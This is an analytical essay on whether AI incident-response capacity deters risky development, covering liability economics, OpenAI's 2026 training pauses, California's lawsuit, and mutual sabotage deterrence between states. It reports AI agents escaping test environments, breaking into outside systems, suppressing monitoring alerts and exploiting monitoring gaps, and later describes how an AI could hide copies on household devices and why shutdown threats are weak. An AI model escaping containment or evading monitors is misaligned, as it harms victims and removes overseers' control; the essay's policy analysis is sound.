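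The Paris Call's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada, according to The Next Web. A shared alert would be useful, since Hugging Face spent days without one. But the Call sets no deadline, so OpenAI could have waited the same four weeks to tell Services Australia without breaking its promise. The Call also provides for outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company could decide against it.

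The Manchester Compact could reach further because the G20 includes the United States, China, the EU and Australia. But the four guardrails the Prime Minister's Office has published are broad, and a country could support them all without having anyone on call to respond to an incident. Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading AI companies had said intervention was needed, which may make it easier to agree on something more specific.

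A useful agreement on incident response could be short. Each government would name an office that answers at any hour, require companies on its territory to preserve logs when another member asks, and give that office the power to isolate the machines involved for up to 72 hours. A judge in the country where the machines are could then extend or cancel the order. The country that made the request would have to explain its evidence and pay for the damage if it had been careless.

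In the invented freight company example, the foreign cloud provider took 11 hours to isolate the machines after its government received a request. A standing power of this kind could save the time officials would otherwise spend looking for a legal basis. The provider's engineers would still have to find the right machines, which they would do faster if they had practised.

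## Can a capacity to respond deter companies from risky development?

If a government can trace an incident to its source and make the developer pay, developers may take fewer risks. But a good emergency response also reduces the damage an incident does, and therefore how much the developer can expect to pay, which may make some risky projects more attractive.

### Punishment, denial and accidents

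Deterrence by punishment, such as a fine for shoplifting, discourages an act by making its expected penalty exceed its expected gain. Deterrence by denial, such as a locked cabinet, discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed.

An AI developer usually wants to have a better model on sale before its rivals do. The prospect of a lawsuit after an incident can deter it by punishment. A power to keep a dangerous model off the market can deter it by denial, because the developer would have paid for training and have nothing to sell. For example, Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and that Mythos later came back in a limited form with added safeguards. Containing an escaped agent protects victims, but it takes away nothing the developer hoped to gain,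 because the developer never wanted the agent in other people's computers.

Neither kind of deterrence works on a pure accident. Nobody at Anthropic chose to connect a simulated hacking test to the real internet, so no penalty could have deterred them. But a penalty can affect the choices people make before most accidents, such as how many checks to pay for, whether to remove a model's safeguards and whether to carry on after an alarm.

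California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, draws a similar line in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" once OpenAI had decided to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight and in a flawed environment, and that talk of "rogue" AI has obscured this.

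### Paying afterwards or taking care beforehand

The law can make a company pay for harm after it happens (liability) or require precautions in advance (regulation). The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations that decide which works better.

| Consideration | When it favours regulation | How it applies to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
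| Knowledge of the risk | Officials know more than companies | Developers know their own models best, which favours liability |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed what the company owns | True of the worst cases, but not of any incident so far |
| Chance of facing a suit | Victims may not sue, or may not know whom to sue | Services Australia apparently never noticed its break-in |
| Administrative cost | Regulation is cheap to run | Courts cost nothing until there is a case, but there are few frontier developers to regulate |

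The second row matters most for catastrophes. A company cannot lose more than it has, so one worth $60 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident would do $60 billion of damage or $600 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell also covers in a later survey of accident law. Companies may even organise themselves to exploit it. In 1990, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as large companies moved dangerous work into firms with little to lose. A large AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest tests to a small contractor.

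Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, since it makes more money available to victims and gives the insurer a reason to check the company's precautions. American nuclear operators have had to carry it since 1957. Insurers would find AI risks harder to price because they have few past accidents to learn from, and no insurer could cover the worst outcomes.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the ordinary accidents that courts have traditionally dealt with, while activities posing "significant hazards to health or to the environment" need direct rules. Frontier AI probably belongs in the second group, although the harm it did in 2026 looked more like ordinary accidents. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), supports using both. It shows that a regulator with imperfect information will set some requirements wrongly, and that companies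 will take too little care if they might escape a suit or be unable to pay. Rules can set a minimum level of precaution for every company, and liability gives a company that knows about some further danger a reason to do more.

### A simple condition

A response body mostly affects the chance that somebody traces an incident and the amount of damage it does. Its effect on a company's decision depends on both. Leaving aside reputation and conscience, a company that cares only about expected profit holds back from a risky project when

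p × q × min(D, W) > G

Here *p* is the chance that the project causes an incident, *q* is the chance that somebody traces the incident to the company and penalises it, *D* is the damage, *W* is the most the company can pay, and *G* is what it expects to gain. The term min(D, W) is the smaller of D and W.

Suppose a company expects to gain $2 billion from a project that has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The company can pay at most $60 billion. The table shows what happens as the government improves its investigators and then its emergency response.

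| | q | D | Expected penalty | Company's decision | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak investigation, no containment | 50% | $100 billion | $1.5 billion | Proceed | $5 billion |
| Good investigation, no containment | 90% | $100 billion | $2.7 billion | Hold back | None |
| Good investigation and containment | 90% | $40 billion | $1.8 billion | Proceed | $2 billion |

Better investigation raises the expected penalty from $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion, which is enough to stop the project. Adding containment cuts the possible damage to $40 billion and the expected penalty to $1.8 billion, so the company goes ahead and the public is less safe than with better investigation alone.

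This conflict is real, but the example uses figures that make it most severe. Containment changes the decision only if it brings the damage below about $44 billion, and only for companies that stand to gain between $1.8 billion and $2.7 billion. A company that stood to gain $3 billion would have proceeded in every row of the table, and containment would have cut the expected damage from $5 billion to $2 billion. It would not be sensible for governments to give up the capacity to respond just to make companies more careful.

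Besides making the yes-or-no decision, a company can spend money to reduce *p*. With weak investigation, cutting the chance of an incident by one percentage point saves the company $300 million in expected penalties but saves society $1 billion, so the company will skip many precautions that are worth their cost to society. Good investigation raises the company's saving to $540 million. With containment as well, the same cut saves the company $360 million and society $400 million. The company then has less reason to take care than with good investigation alone, but it bears 90% of the damage it risks instead of 54%.

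A government can keep its ability to contain escaped agents and restore the deterrent by basing the penalty on the risk a company took. Suppose the law requires a certain kind of isolation for dangerous tests, and inspectors catch half the companies that ignore it. A $5 billion fine would cost offenders an average of $2.5 billion, even if no agent ever escaped. The fine would not shrink when the emergency services improved, and the company could afford it.

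Governments can also deter a company by denying it the gain from a risky model. Suppose the company must spend $3 billion on a model to earn $5 billion. If there is a 30% chance that officials will take the model off the market before it earns anything, the company's expected gain falls from $2 billion to $500 million. The expected penalty would also fall, because a suspended model does less harm, but at roughly $1.3 billion it would still exceed the expected gain. The power to suspend a model can therefore make up for the deterrence lost when containment lowers the expected penalty, provided officials are willing to use it before a disaster.

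These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *p* for any frontier project. A larger penalty can lower *q*, because companies that fear it may keep fewer records, so it could deter less than a smaller penalty.

### Does a safety net make people careless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear some of the consequences. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman applied a similar idea to cars. American regulators had required seat belts, padded dashboards and other protection since the 1960s, and engineers expected deaths to fall sharply. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced the overall death rate. Drivers were more likely to survive a crash, but he argued that they also drove more aggressively and killed more pedestrians.

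Later research on seat belts has been more favourable to regulation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American laws requiring people to wear belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless towards others. People may adjust their behaviour a little without cancelling the benefit.

Banking offers stronger evidence for moral hazard. The US government insures deposits, so savers have little reason to check whether their bank is sound. In the 1980s many failing savings institutions made reckless loans, knowing that they would keep any profits and the government would cover the savers' losses. More than 1,000 institutions failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. But deposit insurance has also largely prevented the bank runs that were common before it began in 1934. Few economists want to abolish it, and governments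 try to limit the harm by inspecting banks and charging riskier ones higher premiums.

The closest parallel to an AI response body may be the public funds that some American states ran to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground petrol tanks. These funds charged every owner on much the same basis. When Michigan closed its fund, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or badly maintained tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the change reduced costly leaks by more than 20%, so the public fund had evidently made some owners careless.

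The danger therefore depends mainly on who pays for the response. A response body that dealt with developers' incidents at public expense would resemble Michigan's fund. The government could instead bill the developer for the response and charge a higher annual levy to companies whose agents keep escaping. The levy would have to be small enough that companies still called for help early, because a late call could cost far more than the response.

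#### The doomed climber

A philosophical argument against AI safety measures goes further. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher and then fall further. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI, in four steps:

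- a serious safety failure will happen at some point
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be
- safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails
- we should not do what we expect to make things worse

This differs from moral hazard because nobody has to become careless. A developer could take every precaution, avoid small disasters for ten years, and then suffer a much larger one.

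Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion as a puzzle and do not recommend abandoning safety. They accept that the argument fails for surgical instruments, because sterilising them does not make them more dangerous. They discuss three responses. Optimists hope that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Mitigators want to limit the damage from a failure. Holists look beyond the first failure, for example to what people learn from it or the benefits AI brings in the meantime.

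An emergency response is mitigation, like a net under a climber, so the simplest version of the argument, which is about the climber's chalk, does not apply to it. The philosophers doubt that any of the replies is enough, partly because safety always relies on fallible people and equipment. A net strong enough for a fall from 20 feet may also tempt the climber to go up to 200.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that failure is certain. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% this year and halves every year after that. The total chance that one ever happens is then below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that each halving is harder than the last, which may be true, but that makes a disaster likely at most. They also define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. None of the 2026 incidents came close to that, and they gave developers and governments a chance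 to learn from smaller failures. Investigators are useful because developers and governments may learn nothing from a small failure that nobody examines.

### What companies did after the incidents

OpenAI slowed down several times in the months after the break-in, apparently without an order from any court or regulator. In early August 2026 it said it would pause some testing of Astra, an unreleased model, because internal assessments had shown a large advance in hacking and programming. On 18 August it paused some training as well, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

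OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. In September, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist thought no laboratory should keep scaling up at full speed. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

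The August measures were not enough. Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

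OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of at most ten days. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI barred internet access, set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, so fixing it helped outsiders too. By late October, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

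OpenAI still decided for itself when it was safe to restart. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

Anthropic said it too had slowed development over safety concerns. Axios reports that both companies resumed work once they had new safeguards in place, and that in July both had supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in AI ability.

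The expected penalty for the harm done doesn't easily explain all this. Hugging Face's clean-up must have cost a tiny fraction of what a delay costs a frontier developer. OpenAI also told victims about break-ins they might never have noticed, which raised its own chance of facing a penalty. More plausible reasons are worry about a much worse incident, pressure from its own researchers, and fear of losing customers or provoking new laws. These motives can restrain a company even when the formula predicts that it will proceed, but their strength varies between companies and from month to month.

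This evidence doesn't show whether a government response body would deter companies or make them careless, because no government had one. The 2026 record suggests that companies will pause briefly on their own after something alarms them, but it contains no example of a frontier developer permanently giving up a line of work.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to impose an outside penalty on OpenAI. In August 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026),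 and sued on 16 November.

Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls it did not have, and that its practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public, which makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

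A court order to change the company's practices would matter more than the financial penalties. California's law on unfair business practices allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each time as one violation, the maximum would be a little over $200,000, although it could be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise. Taking away profits could be a much larger penalty. But if courts did so only after tracing an incident, the company in the table would lose its $2 billion gain about once in 22 attempts, at an average cost of $90 million per attempt. The nuisance claim is stronger because it concerns the practice itself. A judge who accepted it could require better containment before another agent escaped, much as a regulator would.

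By early December, the suit had produced no visible change in how OpenAI develops models. The pauses in August and September came before it. On 18 November, two days after Bonta filed, OpenAI published an account of its tighter safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company was by then monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. It had been building up this monitoring since the summer, so the timing is poor evidence that the suit led to the tighter safeguards. The threat of legal action may have had some influence earlier, because OpenAI had known for months that California was investigating.

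The case has already shown how hard it is to raise *q*. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it would not describe every incident it knew about. If one of America's best-resourced state prosecutors struggles to get the records, a small foreign company whose server an agent has broken into has little chance of getting them. However, the investigation did produce the figure of 80.

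The suit may also make other developers warier of disclosing problems, because Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

Some members of Congress want clearer penalties. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy plan a bill imposing civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack others. At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers under the federal hacking law. He also proposed strict liability for serious injuries or deaths, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability would raise *q* considerably, because the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's files, but it would not change the limit on what a company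 can pay.

### Can anything but approval in advance restrain a race?

The argument for requiring companies to get permission before risky development starts with the competition between them. Axios compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all developers slowed down but each has a reason to continue. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that does not.

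Competition makes penalties less effective by raising *G*. Suppose the company in the table gains $2 billion from proceeding when its rivals hold back. If they continue, stopping would also lose it $4 billion in business, so proceeding is worth $6 billion. An expected penalty of $2.7 billion is enough to deter the company in the first case but far too small in the second. Whether a company holds back therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Penalties, if imposed at all, also come years after the product is released.

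Governments could not penalise a developer after the worst outcomes. If AI killed everyone, no court would be left to hear the case. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of that happening in the next decade above 10%, Axios reports. A rule that stops the dangerous step beforehand does not depend on the developer surviving or being able to pay a penalty.

Approval would also avoid an antitrust problem, because a regulator could tell all developers to wait. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law. Developers have lobbied for an exemption, but Hawley rejected the idea at the September hearing because he does not want them "colluding any further".

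One objection is that a national regulator binds only the companies within its reach, so the rival that keeps going may be in another country. The US government's fear of falling behind China is one reason it has no mandatory framework, only a voluntary scheme that gives it up to 30 days of early access to new models. A government with that fear might approve almost everything. Shavell's point about knowledge also applies, because officials deciding in advance rely heavily on what the developer tells them, and both may fail to foresee the failure that matters. Two of the cases in 2026 involved simple configuration errors that an application for approval would probably not have mentioned.

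Approval requirements also need enforcement. A company tempted to skip approval will consider how likely the regulator is to find out, and what would happen if it did. The regulator is fairly likely to detect a training run that fills a data centre, but much less likely to detect an internal test that lasts one night. It would then need the same logs and investigators as a response body.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told senators that qualified outside researchers should have the same access as employees throughout development. These researchers could object to a test before it began, and an investigator could question them if the test went wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo wanted developers to disclose to third parties their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to making AI controllable. If developers could see that their rivals were also devoting more to safety,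 they would have less reason to fear that their own caution would make them lose the race.

Requiring approval beforehand has the clearest advantage over penalties where harm would be irreversible or larger than any company could pay for. For the smaller incidents that have actually happened, penalties can provide much of the deterrence if investigators can get the evidence, and requiring permission for every test would be expensive. But a developer may not know beforehand which kind of incident it is risking, as when agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face.

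## Can a capacity to respond deter states from military AI development?

Laws that let a civil body investigate a company usually do not cover the armed forces, and no such law applies to a foreign army. A government that wants to discourage a rival's military AI programme therefore needs other leverage. The most developed proposal is a standing threat of sabotage, which is very different from incident response.

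### Where civil authority stops

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that an organisation sells, deploys or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Article 2(3), this exclusion applies to any organisation, including private contractors. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act does apply if a hospital later uses a system that began as a military one.

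American cyber law has a similar division. CISA's power to order security fixes does not extend to the Pentagon. Since 2022, the NSA has had a comparable power over systems that handle classified or sensitive military information.

Governments have allowed limited outside oversight of nuclear weapons work. The NRC licenses civilian reactors, but the US Energy Department oversees safety at its own weapons plants. In 1988, after serious safety problems at those plants came to light, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its experts can enter the plants, demand documents and make recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject. In Britain, ONR licenses the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where the country makes its warheads. It does not regulate the warheads' design, and a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence covers the reactors on submarines.

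The British arrangement would suit AI better. A civil inspector could check that a military data centre keeps logs, has no unapproved internet connection and can isolate its machines, without learning what the models are for. Legislators would be more likely to approve the American arrangement, because the department keeps the final decision.

### Accidents in a country's own armed forces

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN's sources described.

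An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other as it circulated. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war".

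Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that alarm about rogue AI has drawn attention away from errors like this one. A civil response body might also miss them, because the US agencies' definition of a control incident requires uninstructed action, and the chatbot did what the analyst asked but got it wrong. Yet a clash between two nuclear powers could have done far more harm than any of the year's control incidents. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of the same problem in nuclear command, where AI in supporting systems could give leaders false confidence in the information behind their decisions.

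Military AI can also fail in more physical ways. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an autonomous boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another crashed into it and vaulted over its deck. As with the Chinese ship, the public learned of the failure from journalists.

In *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University suggested that the US government fund safety research and testing, work with other countries to reduce accidents, and help organisations share information about AI accidents and near misses. Five years later, CNN reported that American military and intelligence organisations were still using different AI systems and safety procedures, and had no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

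A country could give its armed forces their own AI investigator. Britain has done something like this for aircraft. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review found that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger, and the Ministry of Defence set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010. An AI equivalent could use the civil body's definitions, remove secret details and share the lessons, and call in that body whenever a military AI agent got into a civilian computer.

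A capacity to respond would probably make military AI safer, but its power to deter states from developing it is limited. Fining a ministry only moves public money from one department to another, so the pressure has to come through careers, budgets and publicity. Fear of a rival also pushes states to keep developing military AI. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

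### The threat of sabotage

An incident body has no power over a rival state's armed forces. It cannot demand their logs, and it will learn of an accident only if the rival admits it or spies discover it. The strongest argument that responding can deter states therefore relies on a different kind of response, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in early 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has four steps:

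1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, could invent overwhelming weapons and perhaps neutralise its rivals' nuclear missiles. If it lost control of the AI instead, every country would be in danger.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises, so they would rather disrupt the project than wait.
3. They would be able to. Advanced AI needs data centres that are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.
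4. A government that expects sabotage gains less from racing ahead, so it slows down or negotiates.

This is mainly deterrence by denial, and it depends on each state seeing roughly what its rival is doing, remaining able to damage that work, and understanding what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as one trigger, because AI systems designing their successors could advance very quickly with little human oversight. They want states to agree on a ladder of responses, talk regularly about what would trigger a response, and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that they appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

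Sabotage is not a job for a civil incident agency. It takes place on another country's territory, against that country's will and before the feared event, whereas an incident agency acts after something has gone wrong, mostly at home, and depends on people answering its calls. Even if MAIM works, that would not show that a capacity to respond to incidents deters anyone. An agency that helped plan sabotage would also lose the trust of the foreign officials whose help it needs.

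### Would the threat work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Later critiques include Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and one by the researcher David Abecassis.

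| Problem | Objection | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Outsiders cannot reliably observe AI progress (AI Frontiers), so a state might attack on bad intelligence (Rehman and colleagues) | This is a danger in any race to superintelligence; inspections and checks on where chips are would reduce it |
| Threshold | There is no obvious moment to attack (Rehman and colleagues) | Fully autonomous AI research is one, and vague lines can deter too |
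| Speed | Automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks (Abecassis) | Most projections say months to years |
| Attribution | The victim may not know who attacked (Wildeford) | The risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it |
| Incentive | Stopping a programme costs about as much as losing it to sabotage (Rehman and colleagues) | Gradual sabotage still slows a rival, raises its costs and reveals its intentions |
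| Escalation | Neither superpower could hit hundreds of sites without nuclear weapons, and constant readiness to attack could start a war (Rehman and colleagues) | An agreed ladder is safer than the unplanned attacks that would otherwise happen |

Hendrycks and Khoja argue well that a line can deter even if it is vague. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But a blackout is a single event that everybody notices, while the shift to automated AI research is gradual and happens inside companies. Even AISI's directors are highly uncertain how far it will go. Two governments could look at the same company and disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

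The incentive objection is strongest if only one side has to stop. A government that will lose its programme whether it stops or is attacked may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. If its rival would stop too, giving up becomes much more attractive, because neither country falls behind. Sabotage threats may therefore work best to enforce an agreement that both sides already want.

Hendrycks and Khoja's least convincing reply is on escalation, where they compare MAIM to America's efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. America and Iran were at war by the spring after they wrote. Whatever caused that war, the comparison does little to suggest that repeated disruption keeps the peace, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more sympathetic to deterrence, but they warn that it would become dangerously unstable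 if better defences ruled out cyberattacks and left only missiles.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that a Chinese threat of sabotage would deter the United States if it were leading in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. Raising each step to 80% would still give only 51%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that several uncertain steps must all hold for the threat to work.

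MAIM also conflicts with preventing accidents. Delaney notes that people who favour it might want laboratories to forgo the highest level of security, so that rivals can observe their work and do not have to resort to missiles. An incident body would usually want stronger security, because weak security makes it easier for thieves to break in and for AI agents to escape.

### Deterring the AI system itself

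Gruetzemacher's claim about deterrence concerns AI systems rather than governments. He argues that good defences would discourage an AI system from trying to take control. Physical switches and cryptographic locks would block the most reliable methods, leaving the system with uncertain ones such as manipulating people. Shutdown threats would also be more credible if food and power supplies could withstand a shutdown.

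The argument applies only to adversarial incidents, and it assumes that the AI system plans ahead, predicts how people will respond and believes that they will really act. The system also has to expect a better result from waiting than from trying and failing. An agent that keeps attacking obstacles to its task may do none of this. The failed escape at OpenAI in May did not stop other agents from trying.

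A system that does plan ahead may still decide to try. Gruetzemacher accepts that a system might take significant risks if it expects its developer to replace it soon, because it would lose its chance by waiting. He also describes how a system could hide pieces of itself on household devices and start again once people relaxed their controls. It would then lose much less by failing, and it would have learned from the attempt.

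The threat of a shutdown is not very credible yet, at least in the United States. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. If companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might not know where the system was running, and backup generators might keep it going. In two recent events, data centres kept working after losing their connection to the grid. The paper adds that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. An AI system with access to the paper could learn how weak the threat is.

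### Does the ability to recover make states bolder?

Mazarr wants to replace sabotage threats with resilience. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would disperse and protect its own so that an attack could not succeed. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt, inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

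The main counterargument also comes from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. Strategists feared that good defences could make war more likely, because a country that had them might risk striking first and hope to shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. This resembles moral hazard in companies, but a state that misjudges the risk can start a war.

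The effect of resilience probably depends on what a government expects to survive. A government confident that it could withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race. RAND argued in July 2026 that, under plausible scenarios, countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they are even modestly more resilient. But a government may also be confident that it could contain its own military AI if it escaped, which gives it less reason to be careful with that AI.

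The same emergency service could produce both kinds of confidence. No government has had such a service long enough to provide direct evidence of which would matter more. A sensible precaution would be not to tell defence ministries that containment is reliable when it has worked only on small incidents.

Hendrycks and Khoja would raise another objection to Mazarr's plan, that a rival might see heavily protected data centres as the first stage of a bid for dominance and attack before they were finished. Mazarr hopes promises and openness would prevent this, but admits there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

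### Telling an accident from an attack

Suppose an American company's test agent gets into a Chinese air defence network. Officials in Beijing would see an intruder using American machines, but they would not know whether it was a mistake or the start of an attack. An attacker would also claim it was a mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger" in a crisis.

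A threat of covert sabotage would make this problem worse, because good sabotage looks like a malfunction. The Stuxnet program, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 while sending normal readings to the control room. If the superpowers adopted MAIM, each would have reason to suspect sabotage whenever its own AI systems failed.

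Some responses to an escaped AI system would also look like attacks. Gruetzemacher points out that no country could manage a major incident across borders without either co-operating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He mentions high-altitude nuclear explosions, which destroy electronics over a wide area, as a possible last resort against a rogue AI. Delaney lists such explosions among the ways China might sabotage American AI.

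A response body could help by quickly finding out whose agent it was. This took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but a military commander who believed an attack was under way might respond within hours. If the body could match the intrusion to a developer's logs, it could stop the agent and send Beijing facts such as when the agent got in, which addresses it used and what software it left behind. These facts would help Beijing remove the agent, and that help would be more persuasive than an apology.

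In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement could cover any AI agent that enters another country's military or nuclear systems. It would have to name the people who make and take the call, because a hotline alone is not enough. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly, although the two armies had a hotline. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

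The body's position in government would affect whether a rival believed it. The NSA helped to write America's guidance on control incidents, but for most of the time since 2010 its director has also commanded the force that carries out American cyberattacks. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt a reassuring call from the NSA. A civilian agency with a record of admitting its own country's mistakes would be more believable.

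Proof is also getting harder. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said that AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A government could easily forge logs after an incident. To guard against this, developers could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral organisation. If they later released some of the logs, a rival could check that nobody had altered them since that day, but not that they were complete or genuine to begin with.

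### Evidence that could change leaders' minds

A response body might influence military decisions most by changing what leaders believe about the risks. Suppose a government expects a military AI project to bring benefits worth $1 trillion and thinks losing control of it would cost $20 trillion. The project is worth the risk only if the chance of losing control is below about 5%. Leaders who believe the chance is 3% will go ahead, but they would stop if published investigations raised their estimate to 7%.

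Suppose the government also builds an emergency service that would halve the harm from losing control. The highest chance of losing control that its leaders will accept rises to about 10%, so they go ahead even though they believe the chance is 7%. These figures are invented, but they show why the investigator's findings may restrain a state when the emergency service does not.

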